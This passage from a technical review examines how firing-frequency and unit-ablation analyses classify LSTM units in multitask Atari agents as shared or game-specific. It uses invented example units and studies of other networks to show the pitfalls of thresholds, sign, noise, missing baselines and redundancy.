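| 3 | 0 in all six | 0 | 0 | Unused | Strongly affects the choice of action |
| 4 | 0.008 in five, 0.012 in one | 1 | 0.052 | Task-specific | Responds almost equally in all six |
| 5 | 0.30 in all six | 6 | 1.80 | Task-general | Responds to six unrelated things |
| 6 | 0.30 in all six | 6 | 1.80 | Task-general | Detects threats in every game |

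Only unit 6 is the kind of unit Sharma and colleagues meant when they argued for features shared across games, yet it ranks below the constant unit and ties with unit 5.

### Constant outputs and changes of sign

Unit 1 has the same output whatever is on the screen. It only adds a fixed amount to each action's score, which the network could also do by changing the constant b_a in the policy output. Unit 3 is also constant but has more influence. If its weight to the "fire" action is 4, it adds 1.0 to that action's score, which multiplies the odds of choosing "fire" over an action the unit doesn't affect by about 2.7. The profile puts these two constants at opposite ends of the plot because one is above 0.3 and the other is below it.

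Unit 2 separates the games into two groups of three, which supplies one of the roughly 2.6 bits needed to identify one game out of six. The Atari networks need this kind of information because they receive no game label. But the absolute value in the firing rule makes unit 2 indistinguishable from a constant.

Ignoring the sign is harmless only if a unit's output keeps the same sign in all games. The outgoing weights are the same in every game, so a change of sign reverses the unit's effect on the action scores. If unit 2 has a weight of 1 to some action, that action's score is 1.6 higher in the first three games than in the other three, which makes the odds of choosing it about five times as high.

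Large language models contain rough counterparts to the constant unit. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a few activations up to 100,000 times larger than the rest. These stay nearly constant whatever the input, and the models need them as bias terms. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the internal states containing such activations also keep nearly the same size and direction across tasks. Unlike unit 1, these activations appear only at certain positions in a text, such as the first token.

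Other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's outputs as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers often report how often each feature fires. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a family of features that are active more than 90% of the time but have no clear connection to meaning. Counting the contexts in which these features fire would make them look extremely general.

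Sign matters in these models too. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in the language model Gemma 2 2B. Many form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An autoencoder's feature activations can't be negative, so it needs two features to represent both directions along a line. In some pairs, the active feature often switches when the topic of the text changes. A measure based on absolute value would treat both directions as the same and miss the switch.

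### Units near a threshold

Sharma and colleagues report results for only one pair of thresholds. Changing either one changes the number of games for which some of the invented units fire:

| Output threshold | Cut-off | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 1% | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 1% | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
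| 0.3 | 0.5% | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Unit 4 can look fully general, specific to one game or unused, depending on which of several reasonable cut-offs the analyst chooses. Sweeping both thresholds would show how many real units are this sensitive to the choice, and whether the difference between the active-sampling and uniform-sampling agents persists. The sweep would need no new recordings if the analyst had kept the raw outputs. Even a stable count can mislead, since units 2, 5 and 6 keep the same count at every setting in the table but only unit 6 is classified correctly.

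The low cut-off is meant to protect units that detect rare events, and work on other networks supports this aim. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between how often a feature fires and how well a written description predicts its firing. One of the best-described features, for a diaphragm raised on one side, fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples (0.03%). Even a 1% cut-off would have discarded it while keeping a poorly described feature that fired on 99.3% of samples.

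Thresholds also affect more established measures of selectivity. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures to the same units in AlexNet, an image-recognition network. One unit looked like a detector for monarch butterflies, since 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed one. But the test included 1,241 monarch butterflies. At the lower threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, more than 99% of the images that exceeded it showed something else. Butterflies made up less than 0.2% of the images, so even a modest response rate to other pictures produced far more false alarms than hits.

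Gale and colleagues also used a class-selectivity index, which compares a unit's mean activity for its favourite class with its mean activity for all the others:

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The index runs from 0 for equal activity to 1 for activity in only one class. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested scored above 0.9, but only 14 had more than 90% of their top 60 images from a single class. Using unit 4's firing fractions in the formula in place of mean activity gives (0.012 − 0.008)/(0.012 + 0.008) = 0.2. By this measure the unit is fairly even across games, although the firing count classifies it as specific to one.

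*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), which introduced the index for neural networks, notes that the index can miss informative units, because a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) found that, in one network, the index and the top-60 type of measure agreed less when training strongly rewarded selectivity. This may be because a network can raise the index by making its units silent most of the time, which doesn't necessarily make their strongest responses any purer.

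### One profile, two explanations

No thresholds can separate units 5 and 6, because the two fire equally often in every game. Telling them apart requires looking at the screens on which they fire. The distinction matters because Sharma and colleagues infer from broad firing that the network has learned features that generalise, but unit 5 has learned no such feature on the input side.

Unit 5 might still be shared in the sense that it has the same effect in every game, even if unrelated events trigger it. All games use the same weights from the LSTM layer to the policy, so its firing favours the same actions in each one. If it makes "up" more likely, it could respond to low oxygen in Seaquest because the submarine must surface, and to an open window in Crazy Climber because the climber can go on. Removing it might also hurt performance equally in all six games, and it would then meet the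 paper's definition of a task-agnostic unit.

Real features raise the same difficulty. In Gemma 2 2B, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found a pair of features that seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They strengthened one of the features and had a second language model judge which feature's examples the output resembled. It rated 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71% when they came from other texts. This suggests that the features mark whichever topic is current and have no fixed meaning. The researchers could not rule out a very abstract meaning that is the same in every text, so even this much closer study did not fully distinguish a unit like 5 from a unit like 6.

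Frequent or strong activity may even call for extra caution. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested hundreds of sparse autoencoders and ranked features by their average share of total activation, which is related to firing frequency but not identical to it. The features with the largest shares were systematically harder to interpret and more redundant. If LSTM units behave similarly, the left end of the firing plot will contain many of the units whose function is least clear.

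### How much data ten episodes provide

Ten episodes give about 10,000 steps per game. If each step were an independent observation, the standard error of a 1% firing fraction would be

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000) ≈ 0.001

or 0.1 percentage points. Unit 4's fractions of 0.8% and 1.2% would then probably reflect a real difference between games.

But successive steps are not independent. The screen changes little from one step to the next, and the LSTM layer carries its memory forward, so a unit that is firing now will probably still be firing a moment later. This is autocorrelation. If ρ_k is the correlation between a unit's firing at two steps that lie k steps apart, N steps contain about as much information as

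N_eff = N / (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + 2ρ₃ + …)

independent steps. Suppose the unit fires in runs that start at random times and last 25 steps on average. Then 10,000 steps are worth only about 200 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 0.7 percentage points. The 100 firing steps that put the unit over the cut-off amount to about four runs.

Errors of this size can make a unit look task-specific when it isn't. A unit with a true firing fraction of 0.8% in all six games, again firing in runs of 25 steps, has about a 31% chance of reaching 1% in any one game over ten episodes. About four times in five, it will count as firing for one, two or three of the six games, and so look specific to those games on the plot.

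Resampling whole episodes gives an interval that allows for autocorrelation, because it keeps the runs of firing within each episode intact. The analyst draws ten episodes at random, with replacement, from the ten recorded, recomputes the firing fraction, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate 95% interval.

Suppose a unit fires in a single 120-step burst in one episode and never fires in the other nine. Its firing fraction is 1.2%, enough to count. But 35% of the resamples will miss that episode, and the interval runs from 0 to 3.6%. A unit that fires for 12 steps in every episode also has a fraction of 1.2%, but every resample gives 1.2%.

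Resampling can't show how a unit responds to an event that never happened during the recording. If a rare event occurs in one episode out of 20, a ten-episode recording will miss it about 60% of the time. A unit that detects the event will therefore often look silent however low the cut-off is, which undermines the purpose of setting it low.

Recording more episodes is the obvious remedy, and it takes little compute compared with training. If one episode in ten contains a burst of 120 steps, reducing the standard error to 0.1 percentage points takes about 1,300 episodes per game. For six games that is roughly 8 million steps, less than 3% of the 300 million used in training, with no learning required. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, recorded 5,000 episodes from their trained agents. They also trained 50 agents from different random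 starting points, which matters because resampling episodes measures only the uncertainty about one network, not the variation between training runs.

### Missing baselines

Sharma and colleagues compare agents that all learned several games. They do not report how broadly units fire in an untrained network or in a network trained on one game, so their plots can't show how much of the broad firing comes from multitask training.

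An untrained network would show how much broad firing the architecture and the screens produce by themselves. This comparison has overturned claims about units in other fields. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, re-examined a finding that a network trained only to recognise objects had developed a sense of number. The original researchers had shown the network 336 images of dots and other shapes, and found that 9.6% of the 37,632 units in one layer responded to the number of objects but not to their appearance. Zhang and Wu ran the same test on a network with random weights, and 12.8% of its units responded this way.

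They also repeated the test on the trained network with more images. The original study used seven for each combination of number and visual style. With 20, the share of number-selective units fell to about 2%, and with 80 to zero. By contrast, when they trained a network specifically to judge number, 68% of its units passed, and about 60% still did with 100 images per combination. The test could therefore detect number-selective units when a network had them, provided the sample was large enough.

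The closest case to the Atari agents comes from Lin and colleagues, who trained agents with A3C and an LSTM layer on simulated timing and memory tasks. They then looked for "time cells", units that are active at particular moments, and "ramping cells", whose activity steadily rises or falls. Both appeared in the trained agents. In untrained networks, almost every unit met the criteria for a time cell, because activity in a recurrent network changes over time even without training, but no unit met the criteria for a ramping cell. This baseline removed the reason to think that learning had produced the time cells and strengthened the case that it had produced the ramping cells. Units that fire across many games could likewise be common in untrained networks, or they could appear only after training.

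One untrained network isn't enough. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) simulated 14 networks with random connections and measured the share of cells in each that distinguished between two choices. The share ranged from 14% to 82%, so a researcher who used only one network could reach a very different conclusion depending on which one it was.

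The scale of the random weights also matters. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained language models with two kinds of random model. One kind had the model's initial weights from before training, and the other had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Common interpretability scores were often similar for trained and random models, and the models with matched weights resembled the trained models more closely than those with initial weights did.

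Matching the scale of the random weights to that of the trained ones would be especially important for a measure with a fixed output threshold. In an LSTM layer with very small weights and no bias, every gate is close to 0.5. A unit then needs a memory of about 0.69 to reach an output of 0.3, and small weights make such a memory unlikely. An untrained network might therefore show almost no firing, and any trained network would seem to fire a lot by comparison. Random weights on the trained scale would be a harder and more informative comparison.

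The second missing baseline is a network trained on one game, such as Seaquest, and run on all six. Multitask training can't explain this network's firing in the other five games. If most of its units still fire in at least half the games, then broad firing doesn't require training on several games together, and only any additional broad firing in the multitask network needs a further explanation. The units might still be useful in other games, since a detector for moving objects learned in Seaquest might well help in Demon Attack. As with agents of different skill, all the networks should run on the same recorded screens.

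These baselines are useful only if researchers compare the numbers. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* reports units resembling the brain's place cells in image-recognition networks, including untrained ones, and questions the special role of place cells on that basis. One reviewer replied that showing a control exists isn't enough, and that the paper would have to show that the brain's cells are no more numerous or reliable than the control's. Similarly, an untrained network with some broadly firing units would not refute Sharma and colleagues. If 40% of its units fired in at least half the games, compared with 80% in an active-sampling agent, that large difference would still need explaining.

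### Use as a first survey

Firing analysis is a useful first look at a network because it needs no gradients, no retraining and no access to the game beyond being able to play it. It takes 60 episodes for six games, whereas switching off each of 256 units in turn and playing 60 episodes each time would take 15,360. It also covers every unit, so the analyst doesn't have to guess beforehand which ones are interesting.

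Researchers still use firing frequency in this way. Zhang and Wang use it to find features that never become active. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues used it to choose which features to study, then used other tests to find out what those features did. Many researchers had suspected that very frequently firing features were accidents of the autoencoder's training. When the team removed the part of the model's activity that these features represent and trained a new autoencoder on the rest, almost no such features appeared, which suggests that they reflect something in the model itself. Further tests found differences that firing frequency could not have revealed, linking some of the features to position in the text, others to parts of speech and others to how uncertain the model's prediction is.

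The invented units show only that these errors are possible. The number of real LSTM units that resemble each one is unknown, and some errors may affect all agents equally and so cancel out when researchers compare agents. Researchers could easily check for several of these errors if they saved the full outputs, which take up about 60 megabytes for 60,000 steps and 256 units. The standard deviation of each output would reveal constants like units 1 and 3, and its signed average in each game would reveal unit 2.

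## Does switching a unit off show which tasks depend on it?

Turn-off analysis directly tests how far an agent's performance depends on a unit, which a firing profile can't show. Sharma and colleagues switch off one unit at a time and measure how much the score in each game changes. They introduce the method as a way to analyse multitask agents "without using any thresholds", so its results don't depend on the 0.3 and 1% settings of firing analysis.

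### The procedure

1. Run the trained agent on each game i and record its score, s_i.
2. Hold the output of one LSTM unit j at 0 and play every game again. Call the new scores s_ij.
3. Compute the absolute percentage change in each game, d_ij = 100 × |s_ij − s_i| / s_i.
4. Normalise the changes for each unit. The results form a matrix A with one row per game and one column per unit.
5. Take the variance of each column as that unit's task-specificity score.
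6. Sort the columns from lowest to highest variance and plot the matrix as a heatmap.

A unit's variance is zero if removing it changes every game's score by the same percentage, and high if removing it changes only one game's score.

The published description omits how many episodes each score averages and where the unit's value is replaced with zero. The zero might reach only the policy and value outputs, or it might also reach the layer's own gates. In the second case, switching off one unit can change the other 255 from the next step on, so the two versions can give different scores.

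### What the heatmaps showed

Sharma and colleagues conclude from heatmaps for a six-game set that the active-sampling agents learn many more task-agnostic features than the uniform-sampling agent. They single out UA4C, whose plot they call "uniformly pink" compared with the baseline's. In the 2017 preprint, they write that the active-sampling agents also "learn some task-specific features". The ICLR version has the same procedure and conclusion but omits those words. The preprint's wording is more plausible, since an agent with no game label needs some information to tell its games apart.

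The evidence is visual, as with the firing plots. The paper does not report the variances or how many units fall above or below a given variance.

### What the variance measures

Sharma and colleagues don't define their normalisation. The most natural reading is that each unit's changes sum to one, so that A_ij is game i's share of the total change. For k games the average share is then 1/k, and the variance is

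V_j = (1/k) Σ_i A_ij² − 1/k²

This reaches its maximum, (k−1)/k², when only one game changes. When m of the k games change by equal percentages and the rest don't change, it equals (k−m)/(mk²).

| Games affected equally | Variance over six games | Variance over five games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.139 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | – |

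The five-game column applies to the baseline, the uniform-sampling agent. This agent scored 0 on one game, and a percentage change from zero is undefined, so Sharma and colleagues normalised its changes over the other five. Its heatmap is therefore on a different scale from the other agents' heatmaps. The highest possible variance is 0.160 instead of 0.139, and a unit that affects all the games equally has entries of 0.200 instead of 0.167, which may give it a different colour. Leaving the same game out of every agent's heatmap would fix this.

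The order of the units also depends on the assumed normalisation. If the researchers instead divided each column by its largest entry, a unit that affects three of six games equally would have a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.139 for a unit that affects only one.

### Units that matter nowhere

Normalising removes the size of the effect. The following invented units show what gets lost.

| Unit | Change in score in six games (%) | Variance | What the games need |
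|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40, −40, −40, −40, −40, −40 | 0 | All six depend on the unit |
| B | −60, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.139 | One depends on it |
| C | −3, +2, −4, +3, −2, +4 | 0.002 | None does; the changes are noise |
| D | −20, −20, −20, +20, +20, +20 | 0 | Three depend on it, three do better without it |

Switching off unit C has no effect on any game. The scores still change slightly because episodes vary by chance. After normalisation, these small changes make unit C look almost as general as unit A, so the colours can be the same for a unit that matters equally in every game and one that matters in none.

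If the noise is normally distributed and has the same relative size in every game, units with no effect have an average variance of about 0.013 over six games, close to that of a unit that four games depend on equally. Over five games the average is about 0.019, so the missing game alone would make these units look less even in the baseline's heatmap than in the others.

The noise could easily be large. If a game's score has a standard deviation of 40% of its mean from one episode to the next, the difference between two ten-episode averages has a standard deviation of about 18% of the mean. The same problem occurs in large language models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of removing five randomly chosen attention heads (components that move information between words) from a model with 8 billion parameters. Across eight tasks,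 the average change ranged from a 6% fall on mathematical word problems to a 1% rise on arithmetic, with standard deviations of about 6% and 4%. Normalising the eight averages would assign about 40% of the total change to the word problems.

Very low original scores add to the difficulty, because a small change in points is then a large percentage change, and that game can dominate the column. Suppose a unit has no effect, and noise changes the score by 5% in four games and by 50% in a fifth that the agent plays badly. The unit's variance is 0.066, higher than that of a unit that exactly two of the five games depend on. The uniform-sampling agent played at least one game very badly, so some of the apparent specificity in its heatmap could come from this effect.

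UA4C's heatmap could therefore look even because many of its units matter in all six games, or because many matter in none and its scores are fairly steady. Plotting the changes before normalisation would distinguish these explanations. Replaying the intact agent many times would show how much its scores vary by chance. The analyst could then leave out units whose effects are no larger than that variation, which brings back a threshold, but one based on the data.

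### Improvements that look like damage

Unit D shows what the absolute value hides. Half the games get worse without it and half get better, yet its variance is zero.

Removing part of a trained network can improve its score. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a very small network that plays Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had chosen the network's connections, and its average score was 337, compared with 148 for random play. They silenced its nodes one at a time. For most nodes this had a negligible effect, but two input nodes were clearly necessary, and silencing either of two others raised the score.

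The problem is worse in multitask networks, because a unit can help one task and hinder another. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, tested models that process both images and text on four tasks: answering questions about an image, reading text in it, captioning it, and finding the caption that matches it. In LLaVA-1.5, they switched off neurons that their method had ranked as critical only for matching captions. Performance fell by 2.7% on matching captions and 0.3% on question answering, but rose by 2.3% on reading text and 2.7% on captioning. If we looked only at the absolute values of these changes, three of the four tasks would appear to depend on the neurons about equally. Keeping the sign takes no extra work and would avoid this mistake.

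### Zero against the average

Switching a unit off means replacing its output with another value, often zero, which the unit may rarely produce. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary because nothing makes it a neutral state for a network's components. A common alternative is the component's average output. It can also be replaced with its output on a different input, or with a constant chosen to do as little harm as possible.

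A unit's output is h_j(t) = μ_j + δ_j(t), where μ_j is its average and δ_j(t) is its variation around that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that setting the output to zero removes both parts, while setting it to its average removes only the variation. For the invented unit that is always at 0.5, setting the output to zero changes the score of every action it connects to and may hurt performance in all six games, while setting it to its average changes nothing.

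With several games, the analyst must also decide which average to use. The invented unit that separates two groups of games by its sign averages about zero over all six, so using that overall average removes the signal, while using a separate average for each game preserves it. Comparing the two results would show whether a game depends on how the unit's activity varies during play or only on its typical level in that game.

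The choice of replacement matters much more in some networks than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage from the two replacements in seven language models. The correlation was 0.988 or higher in the five models whose average activations were very close to zero. It was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero. The same check would be easy for the Atari agents, because each unit's average can be calculated from recordings of the LSTM outputs.

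*On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that, in image-recognition networks, holding units at their average output did more damage than holding them at zero. Those networks turn every negative value into zero, so zero is probably a common output for their units. An LSTM unit's output can be positive or negative and has no comparable default value.

The choice of replacement matters more when the analyst removes more of the network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) used three replacements to remove the components that a language model needed for a prediction, and the results agreed to within seven percentage points. When the test then kept only those components and replaced all the others, the model still made the prediction in 33% of cases with zero as the replacement, but in only 3% with outputs from another input. Turn-off analysis removes only one unit in 256,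 so its results depend less on the replacement, but a single constant unit with large weights could still make them misleading.

### Redundancy

A game can depend on what a unit does without depending on that particular unit, because another unit may do the same thing. Suppose the right action is to surface, and two units with the same function each add 2 to its score, while the best alternative scores 1. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action surfaces when both units work (4 against 1) or when only one does (2 against 1), and fails only when both are off (0 against 1). Turning off one unit at a time therefore shows no effect for either.

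Redundancy can also make a shared unit look specific. If a unit has a backup in five games but not in Star Gunner, removing it lowers only the Star Gunner score. Its variance is then 0.139, the same as for a unit that does nothing useful in the other five games.

In Fakhar and Hilgetag's Space Invaders network, removing nodes one at a time did not reveal the most important node. Silencing this node, which they label 0, along with all 11 of its connections had little effect, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. This makes sense if the rest of the node does harm without that connection.

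Their remedy was to remove units in many combinations and compute each unit's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Let v(S) be the network's score when only the units in set S work. The Shapley value of unit j is the average of

v(S with j) − v(S)

over all orders in which one could add the units one by one, where S is the set of units already present when j joins. In the example with the two surfacing units, count success as 1 and failure as 0. Whichever unit joins first raises the result from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each is first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5, whereas turn-off analysis gives both zero. Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the values from 1,000 random orders, and node 0 came out on top.

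This takes a lot of computation for a larger network. For a layer of 256 units, 1,000 orders require up to 256,000 altered versions of the network, compared with 256 for turn-off analysis, and the agent must play every game with each version. It takes less computation to remove the units that matter most and then test the others again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup components in GPT-2, which take over when the main ones are missing. It measured success by the probability that a backup ranks above a component that isn't one, so guessing would score 0.5. Ranking components by the effect of removing each one alone scored 0.60 to 0.75, depending on the replacement value, while ranking them by the effect of removing each one after the main components were gone scored 0.94 to 0.97.

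Redundancy may also differ between good and bad networks. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* describes 200 image-recognition networks with the same structure and training data. Removing units harmed the five networks that performed best on new images less than the five that performed worst. If Atari agents behave similarly, removing one unit from a stronger agent will change its scores less, and noise will account for more of its heatmap.

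Switching off a unit can have a large and reliable effect in only one game even if the unit isn't specific to that game. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe an experiment in which Jonas and Kording switched off each transistor in a simulated microprocessor in turn and checked which video games would still start. Switching off some transistors stopped only particular games. Jonas and Kording called such results "grossly misleading", because a transistor performs a simple operation that isn't specific to any game.

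### Does activity predict importance?

Sharma and colleagues measured how each unit fires across the games and what happens when it is switched off. They could have checked whether the units that fire in six games are also the ones whose removal affects six games, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. Studies of other networks suggest that the match would be loose.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* tested whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter more to the network than unselective ones. In a small network trained to read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In a network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, but nearly all of that relationship came from the early layers. A measure of how much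 information a unit carries about the classes predicted the damage no better.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), a reply published the same year, argues that overall accuracy is the wrong outcome to measure. Removing a unit selective for beds barely changes accuracy over all classes, but selective units are crucial for recognising their own classes, and a unit's selectivity predicts reasonably well how much its removal harms that recognition. Overall accuracy can hide this harm because, with 1,000 equally common classes, losing one completely lowers it by at most 0.1 percentage points. Turn-off analysis avoids this problem because it measures each game separately.

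A unit's activity does not always reflect its importance. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) computed Shapley values over time for the units of a recurrent network trained to continue a chaotic sequence of numbers. They found stark differences between units' activity and their contributions, although they had expected activity to be a distorted but still good guide. One unit's activity barely fluctuated, yet its contribution was large. A fixed firing threshold would probably miss such a unit.

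Wang and colleagues provide the most direct test for multitask models. They ranked the neurons of two models by several measures, switched off the top 1% on each measure, and recorded the average fall in performance over the four tasks. One measure, how often a neuron is active, is close to the firing fraction.

| Neurons switched off | LLaVA-1.5 (%) | Qwen2.5-VL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
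| Most often active | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Highest average activity | 8.9 | 12.0 |
| Highest score on a causal measure | 18.4 | 21.9 |

The causal measure first identifies the attention heads that each task needs, then ranks neurons by how much their contribution to the correct answer falls when those heads are disrupted. Selecting neurons by how often they are active identifies important ones much better than chance, but removing them does less than half the damage of removing the neurons selected by the causal measure. A plot of firing fractions should therefore contain information about importance, along with many errors.

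### Measuring sensitivity without removal

Researchers can also disturb a unit slightly instead of removing it. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) did this in *Progressive Neural Networks*, a year before the Atari firing analysis and also with agents trained by A3C. A progressive network adds a new column of layers for each new game and freezes the old columns. The new column can take input from the old ones, and the researchers wanted to know how much it relied on them.

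For their first measure, Rusu and colleagues added random noise to one layer of one column and increased it until the score dropped by half. The layer's sensitivity is 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise at that point, divided by the sum of 1/σ² for the same layer across all columns. A layer therefore gets a larger share when less noise is enough to halve the score. They scaled the noise to each unit's normal variation so that differences in the scale of activations wouldn't matter. They averaged scores over ten episodes, and the method proved too slow for large experiments.

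The second measure uses a derivative instead of noise. It is the expected square of ∂ln π/∂ĥ, where ĥ is a unit's normalised output, so it measures how strongly a small change in that output affects the policy. The two measures gave very similar results on variants of Pong.

The derivative measure would suit the Atari LSTM layer well. If we ignore a unit's effect on later steps and divide its output by its standard deviation σ_j, the measure reduces to

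F_j = σ_j² · E[Var_a(w_aj)]

where w_aj is the unit's weight to action a, and the variance is over actions, weighted by their probabilities. A constant unit has σ_j = 0 and therefore no sensitivity. A unit that adds the same amount to every action's score has none either. An analyst could compute F_j for each game from the recordings that firing analysis already makes, without replaying anything. The measure covers only small changes, though. When the agent is almost certain of its action, the weighted variance is close to zero, even if removing the unit completely would change the choice.

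Sensitivity to old features doesn't show that those features help, because a network can rely heavily on shared features that hold it back. Rusu and colleagues trained columns on Pong, River Raid and Seaquest, then added new columns for 12 other Atari games. Earlier training improved learning in eight of these games and made it worse in two. The worst results came from columns that depended entirely on the old visual features and learned none of their own, and the best came from columns that combined old and new features.

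### Removing shared and specific units in recent models

Several studies from 2026 sort neurons by the tasks they matter for and then remove each group. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) examined models that score a chatbot's answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Removing the neurons important for both goals lowered accuracy by 10.0 percentage points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. Removing those important for only one goal never lowered accuracy by more than 1.2 points, even on that goal.

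Other studies do find task-specific neurons, but only after excluding those shared across tasks. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) reports that the remaining neurons mainly affect their own tasks. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) likewise found task-specific neurons by discarding those that influenced all seven of its tasks. The amount of sharing varied by model and task. In one model, the neurons for a test of physical common sense overlapped with almost none of the others.

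Wang and colleagues found a less clear pattern in LLaVA-1.5. Removing the neurons that ranked as critical for both question answering and caption matching hurt question answering more than removing any other group, lowering performance by 10.7%. Removing the neurons critical for all four tasks lowered performance by only 0.2% to 3.9%. Removing those critical for both captioning and caption matching slightly improved both tasks. The groups may differ in size, so the percentages don't show how much a single neuron matters. But in this model, the group shared by all four tasks was not the most damaging one to remove for any of them.

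All these results come from models that process text, and they concern groups of neurons, not single units. In recent work on multitask reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues took a different approach, masking weights to look for task-specific subnetworks.

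## Which other measures tell shared units from task-specific ones?

Researchers have found several other ways to summarise how a unit behaves across tasks, and most need only the kind of recordings that firing analysis makes. The six invented units show which faults of firing analysis each measure corrects. Units 1 and 3 are constants, unit 2 changes sign between two groups of games, unit 4 responds rarely, unit 5 responds to unrelated events, and unit 6 detects threats.

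### Variation within a task

A unit with the same output whatever is on the screen is not responding to anything in the game. Task variance, which neuroscientists introduced in 2019, therefore measures how much a unit's activity depends on the input during a task. If r_i(j,t) is the activity of unit i at time t in trial j of task A, and r̄_i(t) is its average over trials at that time, then

TV_i(A) = average over all j and t of [r_i(j,t) − r̄_i(t)]²

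The fractional task variance compares two tasks:

FTV_i(A,B) = (TV_i(A) − TV_i(B)) / (TV_i(A) + TV_i(B))

This measure runs from −1, when the unit varies only in task B, to +1, when it varies only in task A. A value of 0.9 means the unit's variance is 19 times as large in task A as in task B.

The neuroscientists trained a recurrent network of 256 units on 20 short tasks, such as remembering a direction or choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Unlike the Atari agents, this network had an input that identified the current task. The neuroscientists grouped units with similar variances across the tasks and found about 15 clusters, each active in a subset of the tasks. One cluster, for example, was active in the tasks that require a response in the direction opposite the stimulus. The clusters corresponded to processes that tasks share rather than to individual tasks.

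Switching off groups of units supported this interpretation, because a measure of activity predicted which tasks would suffer in this network. Two of the tasks showed the same two kinds of stimulus and differed only in which kind the network had to ignore. When the researchers switched off the units whose activity varied mainly in one of these tasks, the network failed that task but still performed the others. Switching off the units whose activity varied equally in both harmed all the decision tasks.

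Atari games have no repeated trials with matching time points, so the closest substitute is the variance of a unit's output over all the steps of a game. For units 5 and 6 this is 0.17 in every game, so their fractional task variance is 0. For unit 4 it is 0.0096 in Star Gunner and 0.0064 in the other five games, which gives a fractional task variance of 0.2, only a mild preference for Star Gunner. Units 1, 2 and 3 have no variance within any game. The original study left out units with a total variance below 0.001, which would exclude all three.

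Leaving out the two constants is an improvement, but leaving out unit 2 is not, because it helps to identify the game. Adding the variance between games would recover it. If μ_i is the unit's average output in game i, μ is the average of these averages, and every game has equal weight, then

total variance = average of the within-game variances + average of (μ_i − μ)²

The second term is 0.64 for unit 2 and zero for both constants.

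The 2019 study is also a reason for caution about the Atari plots. The researchers trained 256 networks with different settings and found that the number of clusters depended mainly on the function that converts a unit's input into its activity. When this function had no upper limit, more than 80% of networks formed more than five clusters. With tanh or a version of it without negative values, about 80% formed only two, the fewest the method allowed. In gated networks with tanh, units tended to vary about equally in both tasks of a pair. The Atari agents use LSTMs, which are also gated networks with tanh, so their units may be broadly shared partly because of the architecture. This would not explain differences between the agents, which all had the same architecture.

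The order of training also affected how many units were shared between the two tasks with the same stimuli. Networks trained on all tasks in random order had many units that served only one of the two, while networks trained on the tasks one after another, with protection against forgetting, had mostly units that served both.

*How to study the neural mechanisms of multiple tasks* (Yang, Cole and Rajan, 2019) places multitask networks on a continuum from specialised to flexible. Specialised networks have separate modules for computations they repeat often. In flexible networks, single units respond to mixtures of many things, which may make it easier to learn a new task unlike the old ones. A unit such as unit 5, which responds to unrelated events, could therefore be useful, although it is not the general feature that the Atari researchers had in mind.

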